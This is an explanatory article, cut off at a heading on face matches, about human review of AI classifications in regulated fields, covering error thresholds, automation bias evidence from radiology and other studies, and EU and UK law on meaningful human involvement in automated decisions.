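# Human review of AI classifications in regulated work: when an independent second reviewer is required and how the review is proved

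## What is human review of an AI classification?

Human review of an AI classification means that a person checks whether an AI system has labelled a case correctly, either before or after anyone acts on the label. A radiologist might check the label on an X-ray, a claims officer the label on a claim for an operation, a police officer the label on a photograph of a face, and a drug-safety specialist the label on a letter from someone who felt ill after taking a new medicine.

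An AI classification is any label, score, rank or match that an AI system assigns to a case and that influences what people do about it. It doesn't have to recommend a decision. For example, if a program ranks insurance claims by how doubtful they look, and officers only have time for the top of the list, the ranking determines which claims they examine closely.

These labels matter in regulated fields because they have consequences. When a drug company classifies a side-effect report as serious, it has a legal deadline for telling the regulator. When an insurer's system scores an operation as unnecessary, the insurer may refuse to pay for it. When a face-recognition system reports a match, officers may stop and search the wrong man, and checking the photographs afterwards can't undo the search. Software can't be held accountable for these outcomes, so a person or organisation must be. *Artificial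 intelligence in pharmacovigilance* (2025), drug-safety guidance from the Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences (CIOMS), places accountability on the organisation that owns and operates the AI system. *LAAF* (Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on who answers for the output of large language models, adds a named professional who keeps responsibility for the decision, an output that people can trace to its sources, and a way for the affected person to contest the result. Whether the law requires such a professional, and on what terms, varies by field.

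### Thresholds and the two kinds of error

Many classifiers give each case a score and flag it if the score is above a threshold that someone has chosen. A false positive is a case that was flagged but shouldn't have been, and a false negative is a case that should have been flagged but wasn't. Lowering the threshold correctly flags some of the false negatives but produces more false positives, and raising it does the reverse. No threshold eliminates both kinds of error unless the scores separate the cases perfectly, which they don't on difficult tasks.

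Where to set the threshold depends on the consequences of each kind of error, and CIOMS advises choosing it on that basis. Chaturvedi and colleagues, writing about thresholds for flagging unsupported answers from language models, call the choice an accountability decision as well as a technical one. It is also a staffing decision, because the threshold determines how many cases go to reviewers and what kinds of errors are found on each side of it.

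A fictitious drug company receives 10,000 reports of suspected side effects and uses an AI system to sort them into serious and non-serious. A reaction is serious, roughly, if it kills the patient, threatens life, leads to a hospital stay or leaves lasting harm. The numbers in this example are invented to keep the arithmetic simple and are not evidence of how well any real system performs. Of the 10,000 reports, 1,000 are actually serious. The AI system flags 950 of these and misses 50, and it wrongly flags 900 non-serious reports.

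| AI label | Truly serious | Truly non-serious | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious | 950 | 900 | 1,850 |
| Non-serious | 50 | 8,100 | 8,150 |
| All | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10,000 |

Recall, the share of truly serious reports that the system flags, is 95%. Precision, the share of flagged reports that are truly serious, is 950 out of 1,850, or about 51%. Precision depends heavily on how common serious reports are. On a test set with equal numbers of serious and non-serious reports, the same software would have a precision of about 90%, which is why CIOMS warns that test sets enriched with the event of interest overstate performance.

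Nearly half of the reports classified as "serious" are misclassified, so anyone who reads them will often find errors. Of the 8,150 reports classified as "non-serious", 50 are misclassified, or one in 163, and these are the errors that could hurt somebody.

### Four kinds of review

The company could have a person check every case before the label takes effect. That person is the first reviewer, and a recorded decision to change or reject the AI's label is an override. CIOMS uses the term "human in the loop", from the European Commission's ethics guidelines, for someone who can intervene in every decision the system makes. Here that means reading all 10,000 reports, so the system would save little work. The company could instead check only the 1,850 flagged reports. This can remove up to 900 false alarms, but it cannot find any of the 50 missed reports, because nobody reads the reports that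 weren't flagged.

In a second check before action, another person, the second reviewer, judges the same case while the outcome can still be changed. How much this adds depends on whether the second judgement is independent. A reviewer whose screen already shows "non-serious, agreed by a colleague" is partly reviewing the colleague's decision. In a blind review, the reviewer judges the case before seeing the AI's label or anyone else's finding. CIOMS recommends something similar for the experts who label test data. Several of them may need to assess the same reports, preferably without knowing which AI model the company will test.

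Some reviews start only when somebody objects. A patient appeals against a refusal to fund an operation, or a bank customer disputes a credit decision, and a person looks at the case again. This works for errors that the people affected know about. It would not catch the 50 missed reports, because a patient who wrote in never learns that the company classified the letter as non-serious, so cannot contest it.

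Another form of review is quality-control sampling, in which a reviewer draws some of the finished cases, works out the right label for each and compares it with the system's label. The aim is mainly to learn how well the system is working, though the company can also correct any errors it finds and retrain the model on them. A random sample of 200 reports from the non-serious pile would contain 1.2 missed reports on average, but almost three times in ten it would contain none, so finding none is weak evidence that the whole pile has none.

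Some of the review effort has to go to cases the AI did not flag. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates payment errors in the US food-benefit programme and compares checking only AI-flagged cases with a combined scheme that keeps ordinary review for unflagged ones. If the AI catches every error of the types it can detect, checking flagged cases alone brings 21 jurisdictions to the target. The combined scheme brings 27, because ordinary review can catch types of error the AI cannot detect. But flagged cases get no ordinary review later, so an error remains if the person handling the flag fails to correct it. When the simulation lowers the success rate of those corrections, the combined scheme brings 24 jurisdictions to the target. These counts rest on assumptions about error types and success rates, not on observations of caseworkers, but a real office using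 the same workflow would also leave those errors uncorrected.

An organisation can also change the share of cases that humans review over time. CIOMS suggests starting with a high percentage and reducing it as the system is shown to work well. It adds that if an algorithm for identifying serious reports begins to miss them, the company could review every report classed as non-serious until it has understood and dealt with the fault.

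### Why rare errors are hard to catch

Suppose the fictitious company sends all 8,150 reports labelled non-serious to a reviewer who reads 100 a day. She will see about three mislabelled reports in a five-day week. If she stops reading and agrees with every label, she will be right 99.4% of the time. Her agreement rate would look excellent, but all 50 serious reports would still be labelled non-serious.

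Besides boredom, reviewers are subject to what psychologists call the prevalence effect: people miss more targets when targets are rare. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reanalyses an experiment in which 57 undergraduates sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous and non-cancerous. Everyone began with two blocks in which half the images showed cancerous cells. One group then completed twelve blocks in which only 10% did, and its members knew the proportion in advance. In the 10% blocks, the average participant missed 51.1% of the cancerous cells, a higher rate than when half the images showed cancerous cells.

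Those participants were students looking at pictures for course credit, so the figure does not carry over to drug-safety professionals reading letters, but the direction of the result probably does. One in ten is sixteen times as common as one in 163. In a 2025 study by Biro and colleagues, cited in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), physicians caught only about a quarter to a third of the errors planted in AI-drafted messages to patients.

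In the blood-cell experiment, Epping and colleagues drew seven judgements at random for each image and took the majority. This reduced errors in most conditions, but at 10% prevalence the miss rate rose as the group grew. For example, if each of three people independently spots a cancerous cell with probability *p*, the majority spots it with probability *p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*), which is smaller than *p* whenever *p* is below one half. The students' average *p* was 0.489, which gives a majority of three a probability of about 0.484. In practice the voters are not independent, because they all see the same low prevalence and lean the same way. This result applies to majority votes, and the arithmetic is different when a second reviewer's objection alone is enough to stop a case.

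Improving the AI makes the checking harder. If a new version missed 10 serious reports instead of 50 and changed nothing else, the reviewer would be looking for one error in every 811 reports. The company should still want the new version because it misses fewer serious reports. But CIOMS notes that high-performing systems may need their own monitoring strategies because people are more likely to miss very rare errors than frequent ones.

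### Token review and substantive review

The reviewer who confirms the AI's label 8,150 times without reading the reports has carried out a token review, often called rubber-stamping. In a substantive review, she would assess each report itself and could choose a different label.

The most useful recent definition comes from *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), published by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises how EU institutions handle personal data. It defines oversight as meaningful when a person takes an active part and the system's decisions get better as a result. A formality or a symbolic gesture doesn't qualify. This is a working definition, and the paper disclaims any legal interpretation. The paper also focuses on real-time oversight, when a person can still intervene before the output takes effect, so its definition fits the two checks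 before action better than it fits appeals or sampling.

By this standard, a review counts only if decisions come out better than they would have without the reviewer. This is a good, demanding test, but it is hard to apply to a single case. In the non-serious pile, 8,100 of the 8,150 labels are correct. On those 8,100, a careful reviewer who reads every report will agree with the AI, improve no decisions, and record the same answers as a colleague who accepted the labels without reading anything. Her improvement is visible only across the whole pile, in how many of the 50 wrong labels she finds.

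Counting overrides does not solve this problem, because a high count can come with worse decisions. Someone who overrode 200 labels in that pile at random would catch about one serious report and mislabel about 199 others.

Whether an individual case received human review therefore depends on what the reviewer did. Chaturvedi and colleagues distinguish ceremonial sign-off from review in which the reviewer actively questions the evidence, uncertainty and reasoning behind an output. They report repeated warnings in the research that active review decays into ceremonial sign-off when reviewers have too much to do or the AI's text reads smoothly. Most independent evaluations of oversight in their survey took place under simulated conditions, so there is less evidence on how often this happens in working offices than the warnings suggest.

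Public bodies provide several real cases of token review. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's employment services used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three groups that received different levels of help. Advisers had formal authority to override it. According to the EDPS, they also had excessive workloads, too little training and no clear guidance on when to override, and some local managers discouraged or forbade it. Australia's Robodebt scheme matched tax records against the income that welfare recipients had declared. Staff had the power and the knowledge to stop a wrong debt notice, but many processed notices without proper review, under targets that rewarded volume. Robodebt used no sophisticated AI, which suggests that token review has at least as much to do with how an office is run as with how impressive the technology is.

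Automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated output even when other available information contradicts it, can produce the same result without any pressure from managers. According to the EDPS, a decision is in effect automated if a person accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it. Where staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the EDPS wants the organisation to treat the system as though it were running on its own. The drug company would then plan for the non-serious pile as if no human had looked at it, regardless of what the sign-off column contains.

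## Why can one human reviewer miss the AI's errors?

A reviewer with enough time and a supportive manager can still accept a wrong label. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* defines two kinds of error she can make. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice despite having information that contradicts it. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the system didn't prompt her to. At the fictitious drug company, letting one of the 900 false alarms stand is an error of commission, and leaving one of the 50 missed reports in the non-serious pile is an error of omission.

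AI tools sometimes improve clinicians' decisions and sometimes don't, according to *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), which screened 5,850 articles and reviewed the 45 relevant ones. Much of this inconsistency is easier to understand if one separates the cases where the AI is right, in which trusting it helps, from those where it is wrong, in which trusting it hurts.

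### Anchoring on the displayed answer

People who see an answer before forming their own tend to start from it and adjust too little, which psychologists call anchoring. A reviewer who opens a letter already labeled "non-serious" looks for a reason to change the label, and may want stronger evidence to change it than to choose a label from scratch. In a recent Milan study of mammogram reading, radiologists followed deliberately wrong AI recommendations in about a third of cases, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Women's Imaging Insider*.

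Later work refers most often to a 2023 experiment, *Automation Bias in Mammography*. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists grade 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested grade, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

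| Radiologists | Graded correctly when the suggestion was right | Graded correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The gap between the columns overstates the harm that wrong suggestions did. Nobody in the experiment graded mammograms without suggestions, a limitation the researchers acknowledged, according to the radiology news site Diagnostic Imaging. Correct suggestions may therefore have raised the figures in the middle column, in addition to wrong ones lowering those in the right-hand column. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review, calls the experiment the clearest estimate of automation bias but warns against applying its figures to practice, partly because the AI was simulated. The simulated system was also wrong in 30% of the 40 later cases, about three times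 as often as the drug company's system. The experiment could therefore overstate or understate the bias to expect in practice, since frequent errors might have made some radiologists more wary.

Experience reduced automation bias in the mammography experiment but did not remove it. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports no such effect among very experienced readers. Nine readers each assessed 20 brain scans with and without AI marks. On scans where the AI had marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the marks and 7 of 30 with them. Moderately experienced readers went from 18 to 14, and very experienced readers stayed at 19. Thirty readings per group is thin evidence, and an organisation that relied on seniority alone would be trusting this result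 over the mammography one.

A more capable AI system can also anchor a reviewer's judgment more strongly. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), a study of how well people check AI answers, cites a 2024 experiment by Khan and colleagues. In that experiment, judges listened to an AI model argue for an answer that the researchers had assigned to it, which was wrong half the time. Judges agreed more often with stronger models, and so they became less accurate.

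### Less search for contrary evidence

The AI's label influences how a reviewer reads the evidence, even when she doubts the label. This is confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits an existing belief. A drug-safety reviewer who has just seen "non-serious" may notice the mild rash in a letter and pass over the line about a night in hospital.

Recchia and colleagues gave participants long answers written by GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, and let them check the claims online. One group also received research guidance from the same model. Both groups became more confident in the answers after researching them, even when the answers were wrong. This weakens the case for using time spent checking as evidence of a good check.

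The same researchers reanalysed an earlier experiment in which people answered factual questions with a chatbot's help. Participants who had more than one exchange with the chatbot were less likely to answer correctly. People may talk longer about harder questions, though, so the extra exchanges didn't necessarily cause the errors.

*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), an eye-tracking study, tested ten readers from the NHS breast screening programme with a median of 14 years' experience. They read 60 mammograms without AI, then read the same images six weeks later with a commercial tool that marked suspicious regions. The tool failed to mark 14 of the cancers. The median share of these that readers caught fell from 71% without the tool to 39% with it, or from ten cancers to between five and six.

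Readers fixed their gaze on those images slightly less often with the tool, 0.44 times a second against 0.47 without it. Detection fell much more sharply, so some readers may well have looked at the cancers and judged them harmless. The study was a small pilot, and every reader did the unaided round first, so the order of the rounds may have affected the results.

The tool's false alarms had the opposite result. On the 14 healthy cases that it wrongly marked, the median share that readers cleared rose from 21% to 39%. The tool gave each mark a score, and readers may have taken low scores as reassurance. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a healthy mammogram on which six of ten readers raised a false alarm unaided. Only two did so with the tool, which scored its three marks at 35, 35 and 10 out of 100. The drug company should worry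 about this combination of results, because its 50 missed reports carry no flag.

### Rare errors, workload and lost practice

The students who sorted blood cells in the experiment by Epping and colleagues missed more than half of the cancerous cells when one cell in ten was cancerous. Working reviewers often look for targets that are much rarer. Jeremy Wolfe of Harvard Medical School notes in Diagnostic Imaging (2025) that if about 0.4% of people in a North American breast screening programme have cancer, taking half of the cases away from the radiologists would raise the rate only to 0.8%. Similarly, if the drug company could somehow remove half of the non-serious pile without losing any of the 50 missed reports, the rate would rise only from one error in 163 reports to one in about 81.

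Experiments seldom reproduce this rarity, because researchers would need a very large number of readings to observe a few errors. Two thirds of the mammograms that Taib and colleagues used showed cancer. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024) chose one cancer for every healthy case to study the effect of high prevalence. A reviewer at work has less reason to expect an error than the people in these studies, so she could miss a larger share of the errors.

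Cognitive load makes automation bias worse, but the bias also occurs when people have only one task to do, according to a systematic review by Lyell and Coiera that Recchia and colleagues cite. In a 2026 narrative review of how AI affects doctors' skills, Heudel, Crochet and Filori discuss web-based pathology experiments that involved time pressure. More than 30% of participants abandoned a correct initial diagnosis after seeing a wrong AI suggestion. That figure counts participants, so it doesn't show what share of correct diagnoses they abandoned.

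Changing the AI's threshold so that it marks more regions can add to the reader's workload. In the study by Taib and colleagues, the median reading time rose from 25 seconds for images with no marks to 34 seconds for images with four or more, according to AuntMinnie. A tool that missed fewer cancers by marking more regions would therefore slow its readers, and a screening service might respond by giving each image less time.

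Over months or years, reviewers may also lose the skill their checks depend on. Heudel and colleagues report on a colonoscopy trial in which doctors went back to working without AI after using it repeatedly. The doctors then found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, in 22.4% of examinations, down from 28.4% before they used AI. With AI help, they found them in 25.3%. The drop could reflect changes in patients or staffing as well as in skill, and Heudel and colleagues call the evidence scarce.

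In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) describes his own research, in which people relied more over time on systems that gave them direct answers than on systems that supported deliberation. When the systems later gave wrong guidance, people who had come to rely on them were less able to notice even obvious errors.

### The cost of disagreeing

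Agreeing with the AI is usually easier for a reviewer than disagreeing. At the drug company, a reviewer can accept "non-serious" with a click, but changing it to "serious" starts a legal deadline, makes work for colleagues and probably requires a written reason.

If a reviewer changes a label to "serious" whenever she thinks there is a one-in-five chance that the report is serious, and she judges those chances well, four out of five of her overrides will be wrong. This could still be very good for patients, because one in five overrides catches a serious report. But an auditor who looked only at her error rate on overrides would think her careless, so a reviewer who expects that audit has a good reason to leave doubtful labels alone.

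Spatola argues that limited time, productivity targets and approval from superiors make it rational for officials to rely on automation, and that they become less able to detect errors when questioning the system seems more trouble than it is worth. His article is an opinion piece without figures. The Polish job centres fit the argument, but pressure from managers was only one of several problems there, so that case does not isolate the effect of the personal drawbacks of questioning the system. This mechanism is the least well measured of those discussed here.

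Accountability might reduce automation bias if reviewers must justify agreeing with the AI as well as overriding it. Dratsch told the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) that automation bias can decrease when users feel accountable for their own decisions. An employer that asks for reasons only when a reviewer overrides the AI may increase the bias.

### When people and AI do better together

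People can miss more of an AI system's errors and still make better decisions with it than without it. Wang, Ding and colleagues (2023) showed this in *Artificial intelligence suppression as a strategy to mitigate artificial intelligence automation bias*, a study of 40 clinicians from 20 hospitals. The clinicians used 200 MRI scans and the patients' histories to diagnose rupture of the anterior cruciate ligament, which stabilises the knee. Each clinician read all the scans both with and without AI, in a randomised order, with 14 days between the rounds.

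With AI, the clinicians' average accuracy rose from 87.2% to 96.4%. Specialists improved only from 96.5% to 98.2%, while clinicians without sports-medicine training improved from 79.0% to 95.5%. The AI's diagnosis was right in about 91% of the 8,000 readings, so clinicians with AI were more accurate on average than either alone. The published breakdown of those readings can also be used to calculate the clinicians' accuracy when the AI was right and when it was wrong.

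| | Clinicians alone, correct | Clinicians with AI, correct |
|---|---|---|
| AI diagnosis right (90.9% of readings) | 88% | 99% |
| AI diagnosis wrong (9.1% of readings) | 77% | 67% |

With AI, the clinicians became better at diagnosing knees but worse at catching the AI's mistakes. Overall, the gain was much larger than the loss because the AI was usually right, so the tool is a clear success for an organisation that wants accurate diagnoses. If the organisation also cites its clinicians as a safeguard against the tool's errors, the relevant result is in the bottom row.

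Wang and colleagues counted automation bias whenever a clinician who had been right alone gave a wrong diagnosis after seeing a wrong one from the AI. This happened 132 times, accounting for 45.5% of the 290 errors that clinicians made with AI help. The percentage probably overstates the bias, because people don't always give the same answer to the same scan twice, and this inconsistency may explain some of the 132 errors. In about 64 other readings where the AI was wrong, clinicians changed from a wrong diagnosis to the right one, so the net loss was about 70 correct diagnoses.

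The wider literature is less favourable to teams of people and AI. Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023, as summarised by Recchia and colleagues. On average, people with AI did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. This is a demanding comparison, because a doctor can improve with AI and still do worse than the AI alone. Teams lost performance on decision tasks and gained on content-creation tasks. The experiments from 2022 and 2023 alone showed no overall effect.

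Vaccaro and colleagues also found that teams usually beat both members when the person was better than the AI, and fell short of the AI when the AI was better. The knee specialists fit this pattern, but the clinicians without sports-medicine training don't, because they started well below the AI and finished above it.

Pairing a person with an AI can improve accuracy only if they make mistakes on different cases and the person can often tell which of them is right. It helps if the person knows something the AI doesn't. Recchia and colleagues re-examined an earlier, more hopeful experiment on checking AI answers and concluded that such knowledge had probably contributed to its results. Participants could have done well by answering the questions they knew and deferring to the AI on the rest. That advantage shrinks as AI models learn more, unless the reviewer has a separate source of information,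 as a drug-safety reviewer does if she can telephone the patient's doctor.

A more recent eye-tracking study of breast screening also found a benefit. RSNA's *AI Helps Radiologists Spot More Lesions in Mammograms* covers the study, by Jesse Gommers and colleagues at Radboud University Medical Center in the Netherlands. Twelve radiologists reviewed 150 cases, half of them with cancer, according to Technology Networks. With AI support, they were more accurate, looked at a smaller area of the breast and focused more on suspicious regions. Their reading time hardly changed.

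This narrower search presumably helped because the tool was usually right about where to look. Taib and colleagues deliberately filled almost half of their test set with cases that the AI got wrong, which is useful for studying errors but not for estimating the tool's overall value. The two studies are compatible, and citing only one would give the wrong idea about AI in screening.

A reviewer can also trust an AI system too little. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a 2024 statement from five radiology societies, calls this algorithmic aversion. In the knee experiment, clinicians corrected 833 of their own wrong diagnoses when the AI was right. A remedy that only made them suspicious of the AI could have prevented some of those corrections.

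### Which remedies work for a single reviewer?

Explanations of the AI's output are a popular remedy, but they failed in the best direct test. JAMA's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023) reports a randomised survey of hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. They worked through nine written cases, according to AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*. Standard AI models improved their accuracy, while systematically biased models reduced it. Common image-based explanations did not mitigate the harm from the biased models.

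Other kinds of explanation might do better. Spatola cites a Stanford analysis that found explanations reduce over-reliance only under certain conditions, especially when using them takes less mental effort than doing the task unaided and when users have a real incentive to scrutinise the output. If the drug company's system quoted the sentence behind a label, the reviewer could check that sentence quickly, but she still wouldn't learn of anything the system had overlooked elsewhere in the letter.

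Showing a reviewer the arguments for both answers has a limited measured benefit. Recchia and colleagues recruited 192 people online to answer difficult questions with two possible answers. Participants could discuss each question with GPT-4, which was right on 75% of them, and they knew it was usually but not always right. Half of them first read GPT-4's arguments for both answers. This improved their accuracy on the questions GPT-4 got wrong, but had no overall advantage. It could still suit the drug company, where missing a serious report is worse than raising a false alarm.

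Warnings do not reliably prevent automation bias. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a review for sonographers, cites chest X-ray research in which clinicians followed wrong AI advice even after hearing that the system was unreliable. Wang and colleagues also told their clinicians not to rely completely on the AI, particularly when it showed low confidence.

Those clinicians had training as well. They learned how the AI had performed in an earlier test and saw examples of its correct and incorrect diagnoses. All 20 of those interviewed afterwards denied that the AI had misled them. The study had no untrained group for comparison, so the training may have reduced the bias by an unknown amount. But it clearly didn't teach people to recognise the bias in themselves, so an organisation shouldn't rely on reviewers to report it.

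Dratsch has suggested showing users the probability of each output and teaching them how the system produces its outputs, but his experiment tested neither. In the knee experiment, confidence scores were on the screen throughout, but clinicians were still less accurate with the AI's help than without it when its estimated probability of a rupture was between roughly 5% and 53%.

Wang and colleagues therefore proposed withholding the AI's answer wherever it was more likely to mislead clinicians than to correct them. They simulated this by using each clinician's unaided diagnosis in those cases, and estimated that automation bias would fall by 41.7%. They built and tested the rule on the same readings, so the estimate is probably optimistic. Brown, Wrenn and colleagues (2026), in *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions*, explored suppression for systems that are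 less accurate for certain groups of patients, and concluded that it can improve the joint performance of people and AI.

Suppressing the AI's poor answers requires predicting which ones are poor. If the drug company's system confidently gave a serious report a low score, a rule based only on scores would leave the "non-serious" label on the screen.

The remaining option is to hide the AI's answer in every case until the reviewer has recorded her own. Recchia and colleagues list this among the remedies other researchers have proposed, but didn't compare it with showing the answer immediately. The evidence for it is indirect. Reviewers caught more of the AI's errors when they worked unaided. In the mammography experiment, they caught 71% of the cancers the AI missed when unaided and 39% when aided. In the knee experiment, they caught 77% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when unaided and 67% when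 aided. A reviewer who records her own answer first should start at close to the unaided rate.

A reviewer who makes her own judgement first may still change it when she sees the AI's answer. In the experiments that Heudel and colleagues discuss, pathologists made an initial diagnosis, and many reversed a correct one after seeing the AI's suggestion. The drug company would need to keep the original judgement and have someone resolve each disagreement, because a reviewer who can quietly change her answer can undo the benefit of judging first. It would also lose much of the time that the AI was supposed to save. The knee clinicians took an average of 14.0 seconds per scan alone and 9.4 seconds with AI.

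## When does general law require a human reviewer, or a second one?

Laws that apply across industries often require an organisation to involve one person in an AI-assisted decision, but very rarely two. The EU's AI Act has a two-person rule, but only for systems that identify people from a distance by their faces or other bodily features. For most other decisions, European and British law lets an organisation either have a person take part in the decision or give the affected individual a way to challenge it. From January 2027, by contrast, someone who gets a bad outcome in Colorado can ask for a human review even if a human made the original decision.

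These laws protect the person a decision is about, so they leave out many classifications that matter. The fictitious drug company's sorting of side-effect reports is probably outside all of them. Labelling a letter "non-serious" affects when the company must tell the regulator, but it doesn't grant or refuse the letter writer anything, and the people a missed report could hurt are mostly future patients. Any duty to check those labels has to come from drug-safety rules. If the company also used an AI system to score job applicants, most of these laws could apply to the scores, because a rejected applicant loses the chance of a job. Whether they did would depend on where the company operates and where the applicant lives.

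### The GDPR: a person in the decision, or safeguards around it

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing that has legal or similarly significant effects for them. The regulation's examples are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruiting without any human intervention.

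An organisation may still fully automate a decision if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the decision. A national law that authorises automated decisions must contain suitable safeguards. Stricter conditions apply to sensitive data, such as health records.

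The drug company therefore has two options, neither of which requires a second reviewer. It could have a recruiter take a real part in each rejection, in which case Article 22 would not apply. Or it could let the software reject applicants, if one of the exceptions allows it, and have a person step in when an applicant asks.

An employer cannot escape the word "solely" in Article 22 by having somebody click "agree" on every rejection. In guidelines revised in 2018, Europe's data-protection authorities said that fabricated human involvement does not count and that the person involved needs the authority and competence to change the decision. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal took a similar view in April 2023, in a case about drivers whose accounts Uber had closed after its systems signalled fraud. Uber argued that its employees had reviewed the cases, but the court was not persuaded that their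 part amounted to much more than a symbolic act.

In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice went further, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor SCHUFA score. The applicant asked SCHUFA how it had arrived at the score. SCHUFA outlined its method but withheld the details as a trade secret, and argued that the lender, not SCHUFA, had made the decision.

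The court held that producing the score was an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when choosing whether to enter, keep or end a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led banks to refuse a loan almost every time. The judges reasoned that if only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, SCHUFA would have no duty to explain the score, and the bank could not explain it because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it. The court also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so an organisation can breach it even if nobody has objected.

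This affects anyone who relies on a final human signature. A loan officer may sign every refusal, but if she refuses whenever the score is low, the agency made the decision when it produced the score. The judgment doesn't define "strongly" by a percentage or any other measure. Agreement alone can't show whether an officer relied strongly on the score, because a careful officer will also usually agree with a score that is usually right.

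The case concerned a score that one company passed to another. There is no such gap when an employer's own system scores applicants and its own recruiter decides, and the dispute will be about whether the recruiter had a real part in the decision.

The wording of Article 22 of the GDPR could change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed restating it as a list of situations in which automated decisions are allowed. An automated decision could then count as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. That would make the contract exception easier to use and give organisations less reason to involve a person in the decision. The bill is separate from the AI Act amendments that took effect in July 2026, which did not change Article 22. It has no effect unless the European Parliament and the Council adopt it.

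### The UK's test of meaningful human involvement

The UK has kept its own version of the GDPR since leaving the EU. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of that version with Articles 22A to 22D, which reversed the default rule. UK organisations may now generally let a machine make significant decisions alone, as long as they provide safeguards.

Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if "there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Article 22B restricts automated decisions that use sensitive data. The safeguards in Article 22C require the organisation to tell people about automated decisions, let them make representations, provide human intervention and let them contest the result. Article 22D lets ministers make regulations on what does or doesn't count as meaningful human involvement, so the government can change the test without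 a new Act.

The UK's data-protection regulator is the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO). The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM), explains how it reads these articles. The person involved should:

- assess the decision at a point where doing so can affect the outcome;
- be able to influence the outcome;
- have the discretion and authority to change the decision;
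- have the training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks;
- take into account the relevant data and factors behind the decision.

The authority to change an outcome and the ability to influence it both belong on the list because a reviewer can have the first without the second. In the Polish job centres, advisers whose managers discouraged or forbade overrides had formal authority but little influence in practice.

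The ICO expects the person to apply these criteria, which it says are not exhaustive, to every decision about an individual. It rejects ad hoc spot checks because the decisions that nobody checks have no human involvement. If the drug company had rejected 8,150 job applicants by machine and a recruiter had looked at a random 200 of them, the company might have learned a lot about its software, but the other 7,950 rejections would still count as solely automated.

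Reviewing only the refusals leaves a similar gap. The ICO treats both approving and refusing a benefit or licence as decisions with a legal effect. If an agency had people read every proposed refusal but let the software approve everyone else, it would still be making solely automated decisions and would owe the approved applicants the safeguards.

The person also has to be involved before the organisation applies the decision, while it can still change. Designing the software doesn't count, because that happens long before any decision about a particular applicant, and neither does entering the data. In one of the ICO's examples, a bank raises credit limits automatically and has someone look at a case only if the customer challenges the result. The bank has to offer that review as a safeguard, but the decision still lacks meaningful human involvement because the review happens after the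 decision is applied.

The ICO's example of a decision that passes is less demanding than its criteria. In the example, an automated clocking-in system flags an employee as repeatedly late, and an HR manager reviews the system's data and issues a warning. That may well be enough for lateness, since the data are simple and the manager can ask the employee about them. But a manager who reads only the system's data will not find out that the clock was wrong. The evidence on automation bias suggests that a human check is useful in large part because the reviewer has information the AI lacks, and none of the five criteria clearly requires the reviewer to look for such information.

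The criteria also describe the reviewer and the process rather than the result. By contrast, the EDPS's working definition of meaningful oversight is that it improves the quality of decisions. A trained recruiter with full authority could read every file, meet the ICO's criteria and still accept most of the AI's errors, as many radiologists did in the mammography experiments. A legal test could hardly depend on the result, because a company has to know whether a decision complies when it makes it, and nobody can measure an improvement in a single case.

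Profiling makes the test harder to pass. Organisations must consider how far a decision relies on profiling because, according to the ICO, complex profiles are difficult for a reviewer to explain or challenge. A recruiter can compare "three years' experience" with a CV, but she would struggle to explain or challenge a personality score that the software inferred from several hundred data points.

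In two situations the UK safeguards are not enough, and an organisation may have to involve a person in the decision. First, an organisation may automate a decision that uses special category data, such as information about health or ethnicity, only if the person the data describes gives explicit consent, or if a contract or the law provides a basis and a condition of substantial public interest also applies. Second, it can't automate a decision if its legal basis for that decision is a "recognised legitimate interest", which is one of a list of purposes that Parliament has approved in advance.

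The 31 March 2026 version of the ICO's text is a draft. The statutory test already binds organisations, but the five criteria and the statement on spot checks are the regulator's interpretation. Anyone relying on their exact wording should check whether a final version has replaced the draft.

### Two people before anyone acts on a face match

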